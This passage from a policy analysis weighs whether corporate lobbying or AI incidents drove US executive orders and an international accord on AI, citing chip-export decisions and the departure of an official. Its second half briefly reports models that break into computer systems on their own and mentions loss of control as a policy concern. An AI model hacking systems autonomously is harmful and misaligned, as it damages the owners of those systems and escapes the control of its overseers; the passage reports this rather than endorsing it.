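The calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg delayed the order by 12 days and coincided with a 60-day cut in the government's preview, but they did not stop the order. The companies were divided, since OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, and Anthropic had signaled approval. The evidence that lobbying changed policy is stronger for chips. Huang had pressed the administration for months before it allowed the H200 sales, and no incident or election at the time explains the change.

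Sacks's departure makes the test harder to interpret. He left his post in late March, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the strongest opponent of regulation lost his daily influence just as the evidence of danger appeared. If he had stayed, the government might have responded less strongly to the same model, or not at all.

Even so, incidents best explain what the documents cover. The December order named no danger from AI itself. The June order added hacking, which Mythos had just demonstrated, and kept nearly everything else. The September accord added models that break into systems on their own, which three of the signatories had just reported. Biden's order had covered loss of control in 2023, but Trump's release policy covered it only after the break-ins.
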